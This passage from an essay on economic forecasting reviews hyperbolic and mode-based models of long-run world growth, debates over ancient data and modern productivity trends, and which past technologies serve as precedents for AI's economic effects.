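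The yearly version adds 62 observations, all from after 1950, to a record that otherwise has 35. If the model is right, they should make almost no difference, because it already allows for the length of each gap between observations. The result does change, which suggests that the model leaves something out. Roodman suggests that output swings around a trend in the short run, so a good year tends to come before a weaker one. In closely spaced data, these swings look like growth slowing as output rises, which pulls B down. Spacing the data ten years apart hides most of them.

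Growth since 1960 has also been steadier than the model predicts, and yearly data show this in more detail. Because the model ties the size of shocks to B, calm years can lower B. The first explanation supports using ten-yearly data and a date near 2047, while under the second, the yearly figures are useful evidence that the law fits the modern economy badly. Roodman's tests can't settle which explanation matters more. The yearly versions fail both of the paper's checks on the fit. The ten-yearly versions fail only one, which Roodman attributes partly to their having too few observations to detect a second failure.

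### The same model on other series

Roodman also fitted the model to population and to income per person, using the start date of 10,000 BCE and ten-yearly data after 1950.

| Series | B | Median explosion year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 years |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 years |
| Output per person in France | 0.95 | 2065 | 43 years |

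Output and population have nearly the same B, yet their explosion years are 128 years apart. The two series moved together for most of history, so they have similar growth laws over the long record. But the worldwide fall in birth rates has slowed population growth far more than output growth.

The date of 2028 for output per person deserves little weight, despite a standard error of only five years, because the model fits the data poorly. Income per person barely rose for thousands of years and then shot up, and a single growth law does not easily produce both patterns. When the model starts from 10,000 BCE, half of its simulated histories explode before 6600 BCE. The standard error measures uncertainty in the model's constants if the model is correct, so it doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

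One of Kremer's estimates of B for population is 1.03, about twice Roodman's. The difference in statistical method explains little of that gap. Roodman simulated histories from a known growth law and estimated B with a version of Kremer's method. The estimates were only 0.02 too high on average, though they varied widely. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different data and dates.

### Hindcasts of the industrial age

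Roodman ran hindcasts to see whether the model could have anticipated the big changes in growth. For each date, he refitted the model to earlier observations only, simulated 10,000 paths up to that date, and recorded the percentile at which actual output fell among them. If the model were correct, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a high one would not make the next more likely to be high.

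Roodman's results do not scatter evenly:

- World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from data up to 1700.
- Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data for those fits included earlier industrial growth.
- Output since 1960 has come in low, and the four observations from 1990 onward are especially low.

The industrial revolution was a bigger jump than the earlier record suggests, and recent growth has been slower than the record before it implies. Both discrepancies matter for the 2047 date, because fitting the industrial revolution raises the model's estimate of how fast large economies grow, and recent large economies have grown more slowly than that.

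The model looks better when its constants come from the whole record, because output then stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. But that record already includes the industrial revolution, so the hindcasts are closer to a forecaster's real position.

### What an infinite forecast can mean

Roodman's paper lists three things the equation leaves out that would matter more and more as growth sped up. New inventions take time to spread, so output would become very large rather than infinite. People would change how they save, invest and have children as the world changed. The supply of energy from the sun and the earth's interior limits production.

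To show that accelerating growth doesn't have to end in an infinite boom, Roodman simulated an economy whose inputs included natural resources that production uses up and that regrow slowly. Growth exploded as before, but then resources ran out so quickly that output collapsed to zero. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. If growth does surge again, Roodman thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible cause.

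### How the ancient figures were made

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so each ancient figure in Roodman's series is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of income per person.

For 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, the population estimates come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Other published totals rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are right because their compilers copied and adjusted each other's figures.

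Roodman set income per person at $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Angus Maddison, the economic historian who built most of the standard estimates, considered this bare subsistence. Maddison also made estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and Roodman filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell in step with population, on a logarithmic scale. In the resulting series, income per person rises 17% between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, from $400 to $467, while population grows 42-fold. Ancient output in this series is therefore almost entirely a population estimate, and any acceleration in it comes from the population figures.

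Filling in missing data also causes errors. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death killed much of the population. But in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

Roodman took margins of error for the population figures from HYDE, a database that climate researchers use:

| Year | Margin of error | Weight in the fit |
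|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 |
| 1900 | ±5% | about 1 |
| 2000 | ±1% | about 1 |

The weights come from the formula 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the margin of error as a fraction, so the oldest observations count for a third as much as the newest. Roodman also tested whether the forecast would change if the ancient figures were all too high or all too low. Lowering the oldest by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less, moved the median explosion year from 2047 to 2050. Raising them by the same factors moved it to 2043. The forecast therefore changes little when the errors all run in one direction. The test doesn't cover cases where one ancient figure is too high and its neighbour too low, and those errors can create or remove an acceleration.

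A different way of estimating ancient incomes had more effect. In 1998, the economist Brad De Long extended estimates of world output back to 1 million BCE. He noticed that, from the early 19th century to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he used this relationship to infer ancient incomes from ancient population growth. Roodman doubts that a pattern from the period when economies were escaping subsistence also holds for earlier times. Maddison's estimate of income per person falls slightly between 1 and 1000 CE and then rises by about a quarter by 1500, while De Long's rises substantially by 1000 and only slightly more by 1500.

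To compare the two series fairly, Roodman ended both in 2000. His own data then gave a median explosion year of 2031, and De Long's gave 2022, which has passed without an explosion. Ending Roodman's series in 2000 instead of 2019 moved its date from 2047 to 2031, so the end date mattered more here than the choice of ancient figures. De Long's data gave the earlier date despite a lower B (0.52 against 0.60). Since the time to explosion is 1/(B·g), the fitted growth rate g for 2000 must be much higher with De Long's data, at roughly 9% against 5%.

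### Can the ancient figures show early acceleration?

Garfinkel examined several population datasets, including archaeological ones based on radiocarbon dates, and concluded that they offer very little support for the idea that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but the dispute is over whether this continued an older trend or was a one-off change.

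Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Even if one accepts the figures, they don't clearly show the growth rate rising before the modern era. Using population data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes 0, the value for ordinary exponential growth.

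Changing one population estimate shows how fragile the early trend is. The first row below uses the population estimates in Roodman's series, and the second raises the estimate for 1 CE by 50%, well within HYDE's 75% margin.

| Population in 1 CE | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Doubling time, 1 CE to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 168 million | 1,850 years | 1,080 years |
| 252 million | 1,670 years | 1,880 years |

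Growth speeds up markedly after 1 CE in the first row and slows down in the second. Raising the figure by about 40% would make growth constant over the whole period.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had commented on a draft, agreed in a reply to Garfinkel's post that the figures between 1 CE and 1500 are too noisy to show anything. But he thought that losing them removes just one data point in favour of continuous acceleration and leaves the rest of the record intact. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the only period for which Garfinkel considers the data reasonably reliable. Growth was also clearly much slower before 10,000 BCE than after it.

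Christiano also objected to the rival explanation, in which growth held one steady rate until farming, a faster one until industry, and a still faster one since. Such a model has about twice as many adjustable constants as a single growth law, so a good fit is less impressive. The belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions also comes from the same kind of historical guesswork as the population figures.

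Garfinkel replied that farming and industrial societies differ in many ways, including energy sources, education, institutions and speed of communication. Historians generally think many of these changes happened over the same few centuries. Christiano answered that having many causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless something explains why they all changed together. Garfinkel thought the two accounts were about equally plausible without better data, and Christiano described the evidence from history as "maybe, maybe not".

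Roodman objected in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Growth that rises in strict proportion to size requires B = 1, as Kremer had found. But an economy with B of 0.55 still accelerates and reaches infinity at a finite date, so rejecting B = 1 doesn't rule out an explosion, which requires only that B be above 0. Garfinkel accepted this and said that the essay had switched between the two definitions in places.

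The correction weakens Garfinkel's case without reversing it. His range for the years up to 1700 includes 0, but also many positive values that would lead to an explosion. The early data are too poor to show whether the true value is 0 or positive. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 therefore depends heavily on what happened after 1700.

How much that matters depends on how the forecaster uses the fitted law, and Garfinkel distinguishes two uses. Only the earlier data are useful for testing Kremer's theory that a growing population caused the industrial revolution, because every theory is consistent with the faster growth that followed. But leaving out the modern data when extrapolating the trend would discard the best part of the record.

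Another commenter pointed out that the weight of each period depends on whether one measures time in years or doublings of output. In Roodman's series, world output doubled about seven and a half times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and about eight times between 1500 and 2019. The years since 1960 make up half a percent of the whole series but contain about three of its fifteen and a half doublings. If accelerations tend to come once every few doublings, the lack of acceleration since 1960 counts much more heavily against the hyperbolic law than so few years would suggest. The same reasoning makes thousands of years of slow ancient growth weaker evidence against the law.

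### A sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson interpreted the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. He used 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BCE, most of them De Long's. A sum of four exponentials fitted them with an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

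In a plain sum, each new kind of economy grows alongside the old one and eventually overtakes it. Hanson preferred a formula that also allows the two to help or replace each other:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

Here x and y are the sizes of the old and new economies. If a is 1, this is a plain sum. A larger a makes the change more sudden, because the new economy replaces the old. A value of a near 0 makes it more gradual, because the two economies complement each other. The best fit had three modes.

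| Mode | Doubling time | Largest contributor from | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 240 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 150 times |

Hanson's value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas Hanson suggests that industry may have complemented farming.

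Hanson predicted the next mode by assuming that it would differ from industry as much as earlier modes differed from one another. If the next speed-up resembled a past one, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the change would have come in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson revised the paper in 2000. Hanson concluded that the change might come within the next century. The abstract of another version of the paper puts the new doubling time in days.

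The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends on how many modes one counts. Hanson's plain sum has an extra mode, starting in 1730 with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret. If that counts as a real jump, the speed-ups are less regular. The next doubling time could then be from about 18 days to four years, and the next jump could come in 2032, 2066 or 2162. Choosing which modes to count is like choosing which AI systems to include in a compute trend, and here there are at most four modes to choose from.

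The earliest mode, hunting, also rests on very little data. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with two newer population estimates, of 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. That 50-fold rise implies one doubling about every 220,000 years, nearly the same as the hunting mode's fitted doubling time. Roodman found what appears to be an arithmetic error in the source of the second estimate. Its figures for population density and land area imply 9.65 million people. With that number, the population around 750,000 BCE would have been more than twice the 4 million estimated for 10,000 BCE, and the hunting mode would disappear.

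Growth has been slower than the preferred version predicted. The industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years implied that growth would be climbing towards 12% a year as industry became the larger part of the economy around 2020. Instead, world output took 19 years to double after 2000, somewhat longer than the roughly 15 years Hanson gave as the current pace. Roodman also objects that the model has no mechanism. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of every later revolution were already growing two million years ago, and it ties growth to the calendar rather than to the state of the economy.

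Hanson's reading also implies infinite output at a finite date if each mode lasts about eight doublings and is over 100 times faster than the last. The industrial mode would then take decades, the next one months and the one after that hours. Roodman points out that Hanson could have carried the argument that far. Garfinkel concludes more cautiously that growth has jumped twice in human history, and that a reasonable prior gives more than a 50% chance of at least one more jump. The number of past jumps is much weaker evidence of when the next would come. The wait between farming and industry was almost 7,000 years, or about eight doublings of output. Eight doublings would take the world economy about 150 years at its recent pace.

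## What does the record say if it starts in the industrial age?

Forecasters who distrust the ancient figures can start where the measurements become reliable, which removes most of the acceleration. Roodman gives average growth in American output per person of 1.7% a year since 1820, and Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives about 2% a year since 1870. The Great Depression was the only real interruption, and the pace shows no sign of rising. Growth in world output rose until about 1960, when it reached as much as 5% a year, and has slowed since.

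If either American trend continued, output per person in 2100 would be four to five times its 2020 level. The longer record suggests much faster growth. World growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If these tenfold rises kept coming faster, growth would reach 30% within decades. Davidson gives the modern data more weight for the near future, because they are recent and of higher quality, and gives the long record more weight for distant dates.

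World growth has slowed even though American growth has been steady, because world growth depends on catch-up by poorer economies and population growth as well as growth in the leading economies. Catch-up ends when a country nears the level of the leading economies, as Japan did, and population growth is falling. Roodman therefore describes 2.5% a year or less as the conventional expectation for this century. American growth has also been unusually steady, and Davidson notes that the trend is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

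The historical window can affect a forecast even when nobody fits a curve. In the largest expert survey that Davidson found, economists expected output per person to grow 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. The survey had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, without showing them the longer record or asking about advanced AI. The economists rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

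### Why growth might hold steady

Extending a steady trend is safer if there is a reason for the steadiness. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that yearly gains in technology depend on the number of researchers, R, and on the technology already in use, A:

dA/dt = R·A^φ.

Here φ measures how much earlier discoveries help later ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R/A^(1−φ). If φ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. That has not happened. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while output per person has grown at a constant rate. If φ is below 1, each further 1% gain takes more research than the last, so ideas get harder to find. Growth then stays constant only if R rises as fast as A^(1−φ), which gives

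steady growth rate = n/(1−φ),

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If that number grows 4% a year and φ is −1, technology grows 2% a year.

This theory explains why growth has been steady but implies that it will be slower in the future. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. Population growth is slowing, so Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible. A forecaster who extends 2% growth to 2100 assumes that the trend will continue after its most likely cause has weakened.

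Roodman thinks steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration, because it requires B, the response of growth to size, to be exactly zero unless the model simply assumes steady progress in technology. He calls Jones's explanation, which relies on population growth, sensible, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without slowing the growth of output per person. A rising share of people working in research could have offset that decline, but the share cannot rise forever. Roodman concludes that the centuries of steady growth may be a temporary departure from acceleration, or the start of a slowdown.

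Davidson offers a way to reconcile the two records. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, when families in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Because this structural break has a known cause, there is good reason to start the window around then. But by the same reasoning, the older data becomes relevant again if AI systems can do the work of researchers, because more output could then pay for more AI systems.

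### Growth that adds instead of multiplying

Even within the modern record, economists disagree about the shape of growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain. Textbooks assume that TFP compounds, but *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that it rises by a constant amount each year. With American TFP set to 1 in 1947, it has gained about 0.0245 a year since then. That was growth of 2.45% at first, but the same gain is only about 1% once TFP has reached 2.5. On this view, American productivity growth seems to have slowed since the 1970s only because economists expect a constant percentage.

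Philippon tested additive and exponential growth with a hindcast. Both fit the data from 1947 to 1983 about equally well, but over the next 36 years the additive line stayed close to actual TFP and the exponential one overshot badly. At Philippon's yearly gain, TFP on the additive path would be 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. An exponential curve that matched this path in 1947 and 1983 would reach 3.54 in 2019, which is 28% higher.

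The result also holds outside the United States. Philippon compared ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, and the additive model had smaller errors in every country. The exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger.

Philippon finds that the industrial age doesn't fit one straight line, because the size of the yearly gain jumps at a few dates, which he links to industrial revolutions.

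| Period | Country | Yearly gain in TFP (1890 = 1) | Gain as a share of TFP at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 to 1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| 1830 to 1914 | Britain | 0.0058 | 0.82% |
| 1890 to 1933 | United States | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 1933 to 2019 | United States | 0.057 | 3.3% |

Growth accelerates over a window that covers several of these periods, but its percentage rate falls within any one of them. The choice of country also matters, because an American series that starts in 1820 includes decades of catching up to the technological frontier. Philippon uses Britain before 1914 because it was then closest to that frontier.

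Philippon estimates that a statistician following the British data would not have recognised the break of 1830 until about 1850. The early British figures are rough, because Philippon derived them from output per person by assuming that working hours and capital's share of income stayed constant.

Philippon puts the chance of a new break at 0.5% to 1% a year. If that rate held, the chance of at least one more by 2100 would be about 30% to 50%. The estimate is based on three past breaks and gives no information about whether AI will cause the next one.

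In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) calculated how much data it takes to distinguish exponential from linear growth. When gt is small, the gap between e^(gt) and 1 + gt is about (gt)²/2. If TFP grows 2% a year and measurement noise is 1%, the gap reaches twice the noise when gt is 0.2, which takes ten years. That calculation assumes the forecaster already knows the starting growth rate and that no break occurs.

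With real American data, it took much longer to tell exponential growth from additive growth. Jones and colleagues started with 90% confidence in exponential growth and updated it with each year's data from 1890 to 2022. The data were inconclusive until 1960, because early growth was slow and the faster gains after about 1930 looked like compounding. By about 1980, nearly all the weight had moved to the additive model. Data from 1909 to 1949, the period the economist Robert Solow used in a founding study of productivity, barely change the starting confidence, so his assumption of compounding was reasonable in 1957.

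The additive model has two weaknesses. First, the straight line depends on what counts as productivity. In one of the two main American datasets, TFP excludes gains from better education, and its yearly additions shrink somewhat over time. Philippon adds education back in, which makes the line straight. Second, the model needs an explanation of why a growing number of researchers has not produced growing gains. Philippon suggests that extra research may have sharply diminishing returns, but the model's fit to the data doesn't test that assumption.

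The shape of the baseline even affects whether ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law may take 18 times the resources it took in the 1970s, which looks like an 18-fold fall in research productivity if progress is measured by its growth rate. If progress is measured by the number of transistors added, productivity per researcher has risen a lot.

Holding population constant, Philippon estimates that American output in 2060 would be 2 times its 2020 level under the compounding model, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6, and 1.59 times under the additive model, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76. In both models, output grows more than TFP because a more productive economy also builds more capital.

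### When English productivity began to grow

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses English wages and population from 1250 to 1860 to look for the start of modern growth. When land is scarce, extra workers push wages down. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. By 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels, so productivity can't have grown much in between. Then wages and population began to rise together, which required productivity growth.

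Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death to estimate how strongly population affects wages, and attributed the remaining changes in wages to productivity and other inputs. They found no productivity growth before 1600, growth of 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and growth of 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They estimated the 1600 break from the data but chose the 1810 break themselves to represent the Industrial Revolution.

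The later growth rates depend heavily on the model:

| Model | Growth per decade after 1600 | Growth per decade after 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Adds capital | 3% | 16% |
| Also lets land become less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

All three models use the same window. Steam power let the economy grow without needing more land for fuel and animal feed. If a model leaves this out, its productivity estimate includes the whole benefit. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates of productivity growth also changed between versions of their paper. The first version's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810. A 2023 draft gave 3% a decade from 1600 to 1760 and 6% after 1770. Both versions used 1600 as the starting date.

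A forecast that uses data only from 1820 onward misses two earlier accelerations in English productivity. A window from 1600 includes both, which makes another seem less strange but doesn't show that one is coming. The finding of no productivity growth before 1600 fits poorly with smooth acceleration since the invention of farming, but doesn't rule it out. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the very slow growth in one long-run population series for 1200 to 1500 is within their margin of error.

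### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

A forecaster can look for signs that a trend is about to break instead of extending it. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what the American economy should look like if computers were leading it towards explosive growth, defined as more than 20% a year.

The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another as relative costs change. If it is above 1, firms replace workers with ever cheaper information technology, and the technology's owners receive a growing share of income. Output eventually becomes nearly proportional to the stock of computers and software. Since output can buy more of both, and each generation is better than the last, growth speeds up. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks that still need people limit the whole economy,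 and better computers eventually make little difference. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers improving 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Period | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | About 1, so ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | 1890 to 2014 | No. It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year after 2000 |
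| Capital's share of income rising | 1948 to 2015 | Yes, but 80% is not due until about 2100 |
| Capital growing faster than output | From 1960 | No. The ratio fell slowly |
| Information technology a rising share of capital | 1960 to 2012 | Yes, but more than a century from dominance |
| Hidden productivity growth outside the technology industries | To 2014 | No |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, and that the two positive signs put it at least 100 years away. He also found that, across 89 categories from 1929 to 2012, consumers were not shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, and that the effect slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

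The 2100 date depends on the years used to project it. Capital's share of income rose about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and almost 0.5 after 2000. Nordhaus extended the faster rate and allowed 20 years either way for the choice of sample. At the slower rate, the same rise would take about 200 years. A straight-line projection may also put the date too late, because effective capital grows at an increasing rate in Nordhaus's model. Economic growth in that model doesn't pass 20% a year until capital receives about 80% of income, so the absence of rapid growth today is weak evidence about conditions several decades from now.

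All of these data end by 2015, before the recent growth of AI. Later output figures look much the same. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found no obvious acceleration in American growth between 2002 and 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. But the International Productivity Monitor (2026) summarises research suggesting that official statistics may understate American TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, largely because of how software investment affects the figures. That upper estimate exceeds the 1.0% a year that Nordhaus measured after 2000. An error that large could hide an acceleration in the newest data, where forecasters would most want to detect one.

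### Growth forecasts with and without AI

The table lists forecasts that extend past growth alongside others that add an assumption about what AI will do. Acemoglu's estimate, which Potlogea and Ho discuss, is based on the tasks that AI is likely to take over within ten years, so it does not depend on a growth trend.

| Forecast | Baseline | Assumption about AI | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|
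| American trend, in Open Philanthropy | Output per person since 1870 | No break in the trend | About 2% a year to 2100 |
| Expert survey, in Open Philanthropy | Experts saw data for 1900 to 2000 | Not asked | 2.1% a year to 2100 |
| Philippon, 2022 | American TFP since 1947 | No new industrial revolution | About 1.2% a year to 2060 |
| Nordhaus, 2017 | American indicators, 1890 to 2015 | Computers replace workers at the pace of past trends | 20% a year at least a century away |
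| Acemoglu | None | AI takes over a limited set of tasks | Less than 2% added to American output in ten years |
| Explosive growth, in Open Philanthropy | World output since 10,000 BCE, and models of modern growth | AI replaces nearly all workers | Above 30% a year, plausible by 2100 |

Among the modern baselines, the choice of window and curve changes the forecast by less than one percentage point a year. Over 40 years, that is still the difference between an economy 1.6 times its present size and one 2.3 times. Estimates of AI's effect vary far more, from at most 0.2 added points a year in Acemoglu's estimate to about 28 in the explosive case, where growth of 30% a year would raise output 14-fold in a decade. Forecasters who accept the modern record disagree almost entirely because they differ on how much work they expect AI to take over.

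Roodman's fitted law also reaches 30% growth, from a much older baseline and with no assumption about AI, but the case for explosive growth doesn't depend on it. Davidson found that many models built to describe the steady modern period also produce explosive growth once capital can replace workers well enough. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. A forecaster can therefore start in 1870, accept 2% as the normal rate, and still expect explosive growth.

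Davidson considers explosive growth plausible but far from certain, partly because a few tasks that AI can't do might hold back everything else. Whether they would depends on Nordhaus's elasticity, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The measured value for capital and labour is close to 1, the borderline between explosive growth and growth limited by those tasks, but it comes from data on machines that could not do most of what workers do.

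## Which past technologies count as precedents for AI?

A forecaster who applies that measured value to AI assumes that AI will affect work as earlier machines did. Every forecast from precedent depends on a similar assumption about which earlier cases AI resembles. Many industries can use AI, so it could resemble electricity. It could also change the basis of the whole economy, as farming and factories did, or jump far above its past trend, as the power of explosives did with the atomic bomb in 1945. In Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?*, American adults were evenly split, with 49% calling AI just the latest in a long line of technological advances and 49% calling it very different from what came before.

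| Class of precedent | Past cases | What AI would do if it followed them |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth for a decade or so, after a long delay |
| Economic revolutions | Farming, industry | Multiply the growth rate of the whole economy |
| Abrupt jumps | Nuclear weapons, the telegraph and others | Leap decades or centuries ahead of trend on one measure, with or without wider effects |

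Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to three groups with different death rates, and the statistics don't determine which rate applies. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects not only the theory that defines probability as a frequency, which critics usually single out, but also its rivals, including the theory that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling the probability a personal judgement.

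*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that the reference class problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once, but that statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. Forecasting when human-level AI will first arrive is an individual case, because that can happen only once.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people drop the term "outside view" and name the method they mean, because people now use the term for so many methods. Saying "reference class" instead is useful because it prompts people to ask which class the forecaster used and why they chose it over the others.

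### Steam, electricity and computers

Economists call a technology general-purpose when many industries can use it and keep finding new uses for it. These technologies have taken a long time to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found in 2004 that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its largest effect about a century after James Watt's engine.

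Paul David's 1990 study of the dynamo, retold in Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024), explains the delay for electricity. Early factories ran all their machines from one central shaft, turned by a water wheel or a steam engine. At first, owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the same shaft, so they still had to place similar machines side by side. The gains came in the 1910s, when wiring and small motors let each machine run on its own. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. Aghion and Bunel put the delay at about thirty years.

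Some forecasters expect a similar delay of about thirty years for AI. They count it from the 1990s, when machine learning gained ground on hand-written rules, which puts the gains in the next few years. But the precedent doesn't determine which year to count from. Adding thirty years to the founding of the field in 1956 gives 1986, while starting from AlexNet in 2012 gives 2042 and starting from ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2052.

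The delays for the older technologies are just as sensitive to the starting event.

| Technology | Starting event | Start of faster productivity growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's first central power station, 1882 | 1921 | 39 years |
| Computers | First commercial computers, 1951 | 1996 | 45 years |
| Computers | First commercial microprocessor, 1971 | 1996 | 25 years |

The third column uses Aghion and Bunel's dates for the two waves. Their electricity wave starts in 1921 partly because they leave out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War. The IMF (2025), in its magazine *Finance & Development*, described computing's productivity gains as unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early gains from steam. It took this as a sign that society has become better at using new technologies. If so, AI may take less than the thirty years that electricity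 took.

To estimate the size of the effect, Aghion and Bunel compared growth in output per hour before and during each wave. The last column below shows the same comparison with the years after each wave.

| Wave | Before | During | After | Gain over "before" | Gain over "after" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |
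| Computers, United States | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |

Aghion and Bunel use the gains over the earlier period, and conclude that AI should add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, which would leave output per hour 8% to 14% higher than it would otherwise be. Measuring the same two waves against the later period gives 1.2 to 1.7 points. Both calculations attribute the whole difference between two periods to the technology, though Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from a war.

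Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without using a precedent, by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect (60%), the share of those tasks where using it would be profitable (50%), the saving in labour costs (40%) and labour's share of costs (57%). The product is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. Other published values for the same inputs give between 0.07 (Acemoglu's figure for total factor productivity) and 1.24 points a year. The figures from the two waves are much closer together than these estimates, but there are only two waves.

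In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised the level of output per hour, but growth returned to its old rate once everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, because people kept building new things around the dynamo and the microscope made research itself more productive. In Aghion and Bunel's main estimate, AI's boost to growth is temporary because the gains stop once the whole economy has adopted it. That estimate leaves out AI's effect on research, which they say would be permanent but hard to measure. A forecaster who uses past inventions as precedents therefore still has to choose which ones, and that choice decides whether forecast growth rises for a decade or permanently.

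### The case for treating AI as normal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument for this class in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, because a new capability passes through several stages, each with its own speed limit, before it changes the economy. Jotwell, where law professors review scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal work. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Better models speed up invention but do little for diffusion, which depends on habits, contracts, regulation and the slow redesign of organisations.

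Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so news about capabilities shouldn't change anyone's mind about their thesis. They were puzzled that interest in their essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people. Scott Alexander, who helped produce *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that the crux is whether AI systems will learn to improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

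*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the use of gradual effects as a reason to group AI with past technologies. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI is continuous with those technologies, since a slow transformation can still be different in kind. This objection is sound. A forecaster who groups AI with other technologies because of its speed can learn only about speed from them. How much electricity eventually changed factories, for example, doesn't limit how much AI could change them.

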